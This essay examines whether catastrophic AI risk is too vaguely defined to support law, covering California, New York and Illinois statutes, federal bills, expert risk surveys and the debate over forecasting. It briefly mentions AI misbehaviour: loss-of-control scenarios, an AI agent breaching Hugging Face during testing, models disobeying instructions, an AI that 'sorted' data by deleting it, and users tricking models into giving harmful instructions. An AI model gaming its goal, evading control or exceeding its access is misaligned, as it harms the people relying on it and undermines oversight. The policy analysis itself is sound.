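# The objection that catastrophic AI risk is too vaguely defined to base laws on

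## What is being called vague

Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have warned that advanced AI systems could cause disasters on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Three US states have responded with laws that put duties on the developers of the most capable models, and several bills are before Congress. Critics of this legislation often complain that the danger it addresses has no clear definition.

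The objection is roughly that a law punishes people who disobey it, so before writing one, a legislature should know which harm it wants to prevent and how the required conduct would prevent it. Critics say the people who warn of AI catastrophe can't explain either. They talk about extinction, superintelligence and losing control, but they rarely explain how the world would get from chatbots to any of these, and their probability estimates look like guesses. Legal duties based on such warnings would be empty or arbitrary, and they would cost money. Critics conclude that lawmakers should wait until someone can describe the danger.

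Defenders of the laws usually reply that nobody can describe the dangers of a new technology in advance in as much detail as the critics want, and that legislatures have often acted anyway. A law can require product testing, accident reports and a written safety plan without anyone knowing how an accident will happen, and testing and reporting are a large part of how people find out. If lawmakers wait for a precise description of a very large harm, they may get it only after the harm has happened.

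Not everyone who finds the warnings vague opposes a law, so the case for holding off on legislation needs a further argument. In September 2026, GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* called the argument for AI doom "vague" after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. When pressed for specifics, Coxon had offered "synthesizing a new virus" and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. But the article accepts that AI could cause crises and loss of life, and it supports regulation for that reason. It doubts only that AI will end civilization. Similarly, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (the title is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity) calls for examining "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and says governments have real AI risks to deal with.

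### The terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm. People usually leave the size unspecified, but several US laws and bills define it with numbers. California's SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers don't always distinguish the two. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys literature in which "catastrophe" includes bioterrorism and cyberterrorism as well as the permanent disempowerment of the human species. Two people can therefore seem to disagree about "catastrophic AI risk" when one means 50 deaths and the other means eight billion, a difference of a factor of about 160 million.

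A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. California's law defines it as a model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The phrase "threat model" comes from computer security, where, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, it specifies an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In AI policy it has widened to mean any stated account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and to whom. The cause is often a terrorist or criminal with access to a model. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts outside its developer's control in ways the developer can't readily stop. The model itself then takes the attacker's place, and researchers are unsure about its goals and capabilities.

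Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the required conduct in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves a court or a regulator to judge later whether the conduct was good enough. A legislature has to know a lot to write a good rule. It can write a standard knowing less, but the people who must obey it are then less sure what it requires.

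Laws can also act at different times. Safety duties apply ex ante, before any harm has happened, while liability applies ex post, through damages once someone has suffered. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes ex post legislation that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so that they would pay whether or not anyone could show they had been careless. This is attractive to people who worry about vagueness, because by the time of the lawsuit the harm has happened and how it came about is a matter of evidence. But liability deters a company less when the damages are more than it could ever pay, and the institute itself describes failures on a magnitude "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb".

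### Four questions

Someone who calls a claim about AI danger too vague may mean that it doesn't specify what the harm is, how it would happen, how likely it is, or what the developer must do.

In the sentence "this model could help cause a catastrophe", the harm is clear enough if "catastrophe" is defined by SB 53's numbers, but the route to it is not. "Help" could describe a model that teaches a novice to grow a pathogen or one that breaks into a power company's network unprompted. "Could" is compatible with a probability of one in ten or one in ten million. Even a developer that believed the sentence wouldn't know whether to cancel the model, filter its answers or file a form.

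Statements about catastrophic AI risk leave different things undefined. GZERO Media reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10%. His estimate gives a definite harm and probability, whether or not the number is accurate, but no account of how AI would kill everyone. The claim "a person without laboratory training could make a known toxin by following this model's instructions" describes a clear route to harm but leaves open how many people would die and whether anyone will try. The rule "every large developer must be able to shut its system down" states a clear duty, and lawmakers can write it without settling the harm, its probability or the route to it.

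The questions also matter at different points in lawmaking. A statute has to identify the harm it covers and the conduct it requires, because people must obey it. It doesn't have to state a probability (speed limits don't), though legislators need some view of the odds to decide whether the law's benefits justify its burdens. Lawmakers need to know the route to the harm if they impose a duty to block a particular danger, but mostly don't if they impose a duty to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) proposes a related sorting for lawmakers, by the harm a law addresses, the design of the intervention and the actor it targets. Omitting probability is reasonable in a guide to legislation, but much of the dispute over catastrophic risk is about it.

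### From one sentence to state law

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

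The statement names a harm but doesn't answer the other three questions. Its organizers kept it short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) cites an email in which the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including bioweapons. The statement is therefore weak evidence that its signatories had no threat model. It would also be a poor basis for a statute, but the press release doesn't present it as one. Hendrycks argued there only that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place", since pandemics had not been on the public's radar before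 COVID-19 either.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill aimed to stop people from using large models to produce "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it would have imposed a form of liability on developers (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

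Newsom's objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) is narrower than the charge of vagueness. He criticized how the bill picked its targets and did not complain that the harm was undefined. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, so that strict requirements would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Satisfying both criticisms would require a law that covers more models but fewer of their uses.

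Like the bill's author, Newsom opposed waiting. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", he wrote, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He demanded evidence, in the form of "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, but didn't explain how much analysis would be enough or what it would have to show.

California Compute, an unsigned website that argued for the bill, replied that the complaint about uncovered smaller models would apply to any bill, since none can anticipate every future risk, and that the legislature could widen the law later. The site also quotes an open letter in which Hinton, Bengio and current and former employees of AI companies called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier developers to test for severe harms. The site answers the point about small models well but the point about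 evidence less well, although the tests in the letter are one way to gather evidence.

In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53. It changed what developers must do but kept a computation threshold, which he had criticized a year earlier. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, publish the results of the assessments, and report major incidents. The risks covered are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks, and loss of control. Disclosure is the duty that requires the least prior knowledge of the danger, though the group, which lobbies for stronger rules, thinks it is not enough.

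New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, citing the "very severe risks" of the technology (Waite 2025, *‘A catastrophic risk to humanity’*). It is now law. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which went further than the other two states' laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits do not begin until January 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national compliance standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

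### Congress in 2026

Two federal bills were introduced on July 23, 2026. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national requirements for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes that phrase, which serves as the bill's standard for suspension.

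The AI Kill Switch Act relies much more on rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the numbers. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million the year before. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. This exactness also leaves gaps. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach, which prompted the bill, began in a test with an unreleased model. The bill would probably not have covered it, because the text excludes incidents that occur in structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to third parties.

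At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a permanent ban on "superintelligence" in September. Their summary, quoted by WLRN, defines the term partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The duty not to build such a system is clear, and the only difficulty is knowing when a system meets the description.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of these proposals had enough support to pass before the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could police themselves, and President Trump called the danger a "hoax".

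The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters named AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their choice. That is a mandate for some kind of action, but the question doesn't separate catastrophic risk from electricity bills. The firm also warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

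The proposals have become more detailed. In September, Senator Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* about an "existential threat to humankind" and the need to act. By early December he had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

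Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier bills as of December 4: MONITOR, a revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one with formal bipartisan backing. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In their view, vague statements from politicians have turned into "concrete bill text". But the Associated Press reported the same day, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law or on whether federal law should override state laws.

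Even the concrete text leaves some of the hardest details to an agency. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

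## The case that the risk estimates are too weak to support law

A legislator voting on any of these bills needs some idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and she will probably hear Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

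Two years earlier, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, governments shouldn't act on the estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to using such forecasts to justify laws, but not to people making them or companies using them privately.

### Where a probability can come from

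Their argument starts with how a forecaster could justify a risk estimate to a skeptic. She could point to past cases, a theory, or her own judgment.

Insurers price a driver's risk by looking at past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. The choice of group is never perfect, but for car accidents it might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, and those are the main unknowns.

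A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though none has ever done so, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they know roughly how frequency falls as size rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the prediction doesn't address loss of control.

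The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. A forecaster who can't explain her number might defend it by citing her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that success at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They add that a forecaster's tendency to overestimate the probability of rare dangers is hard to detect with ordinary scoring methods.

They show this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and states it. Forecaster G does the same but never states a probability below 1%. F is better, but the two differ only on events with a true probability under 1%, and G scores only slightly worse even on those. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, F's average advantage per question is of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. Distinguishing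 an advantage that small from luck takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

The calculation assumes that F and G answer a range of questions whose true probabilities lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. A test aimed at rare events would need far fewer questions. Take 1,000 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 1%. About five of them should happen, while G, who rates every one at 1%, expects ten. At around that number of events, G's error becomes hard to attribute to bad luck. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". Still, passing such a test would show skill at forecasting other rare events, and the skeptic could again ask why that skill should carry over to AI. The lack of a reference class is the stronger part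 of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

They also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. A forecaster who has only a vague range in mind therefore does better to report a figure near the top of it.

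### The principle of legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor get from bad estimates to a conclusion about law by adding the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would harm the people who benefit from those models, and the government could justify it to them only by citing somebody's hunch.

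In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, objects that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. He seems to be right, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many drug, tax and environmental laws. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, applies the principle to Narayanan and Kapoor's own aims. The two men want to stop AI from entrenching bias and discrimination, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

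These objections work against an absolute rule, but not against the weaker rule that the more freedom a law takes away, the stronger its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing fits the weaker rule. They support transparency requirements and mandatory reports of harmful incidents, which also limit developers, but to a lesser degree. Under this rule, SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information, needs no agreed probability of catastrophe. The MONITOR Act, which requires government approval before release, needs a much stronger justification, and the proposed ban on superintelligence needs the strongest.

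### What forecasters and researchers estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well for geopolitical events. They spent months trying to persuade one another and earned money if they succeeded. Since no one could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

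The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a high-end expert and a low-end superforecaster were at least a factor of 100 apart. That comparison uses opposite ends of the two groups, but even the medians differed by a factor of about eight, which is a large gap after months of argument. Few people changed their minds, and the written rationales contained no quantitative models that could have settled the disagreement.

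The figures that politicians and journalists quote come more often from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives their wording. The most general asked for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The other two limited this to outcomes caused by a failure to control AI systems, or to the next 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

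AI Impacts collected answers for its next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI. That survey asked a different question, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but concern has clearly grown among the people who answer such surveys.

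Tokson relies on the 2023 round when he says that a majority of AI experts give a 10% or higher probability to extinction or its equivalent. In the published paper, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Tokson presents the top of that range as the result. On the general question the median was 5%, so no more than half of respondents can have said 10% or higher.

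The later round, which he could not have seen, comes closer to his claim. With all three wordings pooled, 51% of 1,489 people gave at least 10%. Random error alone is about two and a half points either way for a sample of that size, so this doesn't establish a majority. "About half of the researchers who replied" would be accurate, and that is still a remarkable share given that they were judging their own profession's work.

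The survey's response rate was 10%, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also complained of a preoccupation with speculative scenarios in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly focused on AI. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. The choice of whom to ask can affect the results. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member answered 40 to 60% to a nearly identical question.

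The wording of the question matters at least as much. Researchers in the latest round thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, they said 2098. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists sensitivity to wording among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Expertise in building AI may not improve the estimates much, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine learning researchers knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety.

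Even researchers who accept the risk don't agree on a policy. In the AI Impacts data from December 2024, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace. That may have changed, as *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

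### Smaller catastrophes

All of this concerns extinction or something close to it, and no US state law sets its threshold there. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about smaller harms in May and June 2026 and got quite different results, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to trust one group, and here the superforecasters are more worried than the experts.

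These numbers don't apply directly to SB 53, because the California law covers only certain causes. The forecasters mostly had in mind AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. But reference classes exist for harms of the size the law covers. Industrial accidents have killed 50 people at a time, and computer worms have cost billions of dollars. The argument that AI extinction is like nothing in the past is much weaker against a law about harms that resemble past ones.

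The estimates become even less reliable as the imagined harm grows. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, a procedure known as a Delphi study. They were far more pessimistic, and judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's median figures imply only about a 16% chance, by 2031, of any single AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does the same financial damage. Part of the difference arises because the Delphi list includes inequality and environmental harm, but a legislator could still find an expert panel to support almost any level of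 alarm.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out in a comment that policymaking requires an estimate of what a proposed law would change, which an overall probability of doom doesn't supply. Unlike most surveys, the Delphi study asked about this. Its panel answered once for business as usual and once for a world with practical safeguards, and the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five with safeguards. These answers are still only judgments, but they are about the effect of safeguards, and a legislature can control those.

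### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades and stayed under human control. They don't expect people who fear superintelligence to agree, and they doubt that a compromise between the two views would help. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate economic power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Spreading it widely would reduce those dangers but make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want lawmakers to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

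One such policy is to reduce the uncertainty. Governments can fund research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is surprisingly poorly understood. Governments can also require monitoring and reporting of AI failures, and tell researchers which kinds of evidence would change a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would count the evidence a policy produces among its benefits.

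The other is resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. Some of their proposals have little to do with AI, such as protecting the free press and fair labor markets. Others would build the government's technical expertise, give it early warnings and incident reports, or protect whistleblowers. They think people on both sides of the dispute could accept all of these. They also recommend, more cautiously, promoting competition and open models.

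They reject what they call nonproliferation, which covers licenses to build powerful AI, bans on open models, and export controls meant to keep the technology from spreading. They argue that the knowledge needed to build these systems is already widespread, that the cost keeps falling, and that a country relying only on such controls has no defense left when a model leaks or a rival catches up. To stop bioterrorism, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which a terrorist needs whether or not a chatbot helps.

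Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute develops this argument in reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation was very expensive, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly available models trail the best private ones by months. A government that tried to hold back the technology would have to keep adding restrictions, and they ask supporters of such measures to say where the restrictions would stop.

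They are less reassuring about current risks than they were a year earlier. In 2025 they wrote that advances in automated bug-finding tend to favor defenders. In 2026 they still point out that defenders have absorbed "superhuman" bug-finding tools before, but they concede that language models bring real improvements and might again tip the balance toward attackers. They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk". They also accept that AI may lower some of the information barriers to biological attacks. Attackers, they note, don't need the years of organizational change that businesses need before using a new tool, so their argument that economic effects will be slow doesn't apply to attacks.

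They concede that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience and isn't good at the coordination it requires. These concessions make resilience and restriction look more compatible, since a hospital that needs six months to fix its software would benefit from a rule that gives it that time.

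The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading a technology makes it easier for a state to respond to shocks. They ask whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more quickly in a world with a few large banks or in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't address the point about what happens when a lone chokepoint fails.

### Replies about estimation

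Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone in this debate makes forecasts, some without numbers. A critic who calls the risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but a vaguer one. Using numbers also helps people state in advance what would change their minds. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million might say that an AI-enabled attack on the power grid would move her to one in a thousand, while someone already at 10% might barely move because he had expected such an attack. Changes in a crowd's estimate can also be informative, even when the event is unusual. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 70% on February 11, while some commentators still insisted it would not happen.

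This is a good defense of forecasting, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept a fair amount of it. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they favor forecasts of AI milestones. But the Ukraine forecast drew on troop movements and a long history of wars, and it could be checked within months. It doesn't show that a 10% estimate of extinction is more accurate than a 0.1% estimate, which a government would need to know before imposing heavy costs. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A forecast of extinction within ten years is open to disproof, but only after ten years, and a legislature has to vote sooner.

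Tokson responds to the missing reference class by arguing that although human extinction caused by AI has no precedent, its components do. Someone has to build an AI that surpasses people in general, the AI's goals have to conflict with ours, and the conflict has to end in extinction. For the first step, he cites chess, test scores and the speed of recent progress. For the second, he cites AI systems that have found perverse ways to reach a goal, such as one that "sorted" data quickly by deleting it. For the third, he cites the many species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. He says "one needs only to multiply" the results to estimate the overall risk.

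The multiplication is the weak point, because Tokson gives no figures for the components and his precedents don't supply any. If each step could reasonably have a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, given the steps before it, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%, a wider range than the middle half of the experts gave in the 2022 tournament. Tokson does show that the estimates respond to evidence. A person who learns that AI systems often disobey instructions in tests should raise her estimate for the step about conflicting goals, so the overall number reflects more than a feeling. He has answered the claim that history offers no evidence about the danger, but he hasn't produced a probability that a skeptic would be unreasonable to reject.

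In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and further research could show that. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before better measurements all but ruled out an impact. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more research can't show whether it will happen. They classify catastrophe from an AI with misaligned goals as speculative, like the asteroid.

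The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction fails because forecasters disagree about nuclear war in much the same way. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two skilled teams once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in such a war. This objection is only partly convincing, because a dispute over whether the chance is 16% or 40% is much narrower than one over whether there is any danger at all. The group also concedes that AI is the harder case.

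Their other objection is better. Even if the distinction holds, it doesn't follow that speculative risks should be ignored. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One saw cases growing and expected a pandemic. The other thought this prediction relied too much on unproven assumptions and trusted that the world rarely changes so fast. Waiting for proof was a serious mistake. The AI Futures Project argues that when you are very unsure about a danger, you shouldn't "act as if you're certain that it's safe".

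The COVID example somewhat favors their argument, as they partly admit by mentioning the comet scare of 1910. Epidemiologists also had case counts to extrapolate from, and no such data exists for AI takeovers. But the asteroid example supports the same conclusion, because astronomers treated the uncertainty of a 2% estimate as a reason to take more measurements. If research could resolve the risk of misaligned AI, then a law requiring developers to test for it and publish the results is one way to resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this when they ask for policies that produce evidence. The AI Futures Project counts them as "75% allies" and shares their support for transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

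The remaining dispute is over who bears the burden of proof when evidence is lacking. If there is no reference class or theory for AI extinction, then nobody can derive a very low probability either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and a commenter asked how they could know. They answer in a footnote that the burden falls on those who want to restrict freedom, so they examined only the reasons why estimates might be too high. That rule is defensible in politics, but it is a lopsided way to find out how large the risk is, because checking only for overestimates will miss any underestimates.

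Their support for open models has the same problem. They acknowledge that spreading powerful models widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that lawmakers should prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This policy could do great harm in that case. To recommend it, even cautiously and with a readiness to change course, they have to believe that an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely, which is also a subjective probability.

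## The case that developers cannot tell what the laws require

A developer could accept the most frightening estimate in the surveys and still object that the laws don't make clear what it must do. Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, comes close to this position in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025). He calls the aims of New York's bill "laudable" and its methods a mistake. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein are more optimistic about AI in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), but they grant that California's SB 1047 would be "a good bet" for someone convinced that catastrophe is a substantial near-term risk and that preventing it is worth the delay. All three complain that the bills punish developers for falling short of an undefined standard.

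### The disputed words

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 placed two main duties on developers. Before releasing a frontier model, they had to adopt a written safety protocol with "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". They also could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk" of such harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

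Frazier points out that academics and AI companies have proposed many safeguards without agreeing on any set of them, so the first judges to hear a case would have to choose among them. State judges often get little technical training, and later courts may feel bound by early rulings based on a misunderstanding of the technology. He calls the likely result a "liability lottery". Developers would also struggle to know before release whether a model's risk was unreasonable, because models can have abilities that nobody predicted. Frazier expects developers to protect themselves by writing ever longer test reports, which might amount to "accountability theatre".

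Ball and Rozenshtein found a similar problem with the word "cause" in SB 1047. Suppose a Russian speaker uses ChatGPT to write a phishing email to an American power plant, and the attack does $500 million in damage. Under the bill, whether OpenAI caused the harm would depend on whether it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. If the attacker left no record of what he asked the model to do, a jury would have to guess how much it had helped.

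Ball and Rozenshtein also argued that nobody knew what safety standards were reasonable for a general-purpose model. They contrasted this with driving, where people understand that a driver who hits a pedestrian usually isn't at fault if his brakes failed, but is if he was looking at his phone.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later amended it to require developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Ball still objected to the bill in *SB 1047 is amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The critical harms included providing "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He argued that users could trick nearly any model into giving instructions of some kind, and a court would have to decide whether they were precise enough to count.

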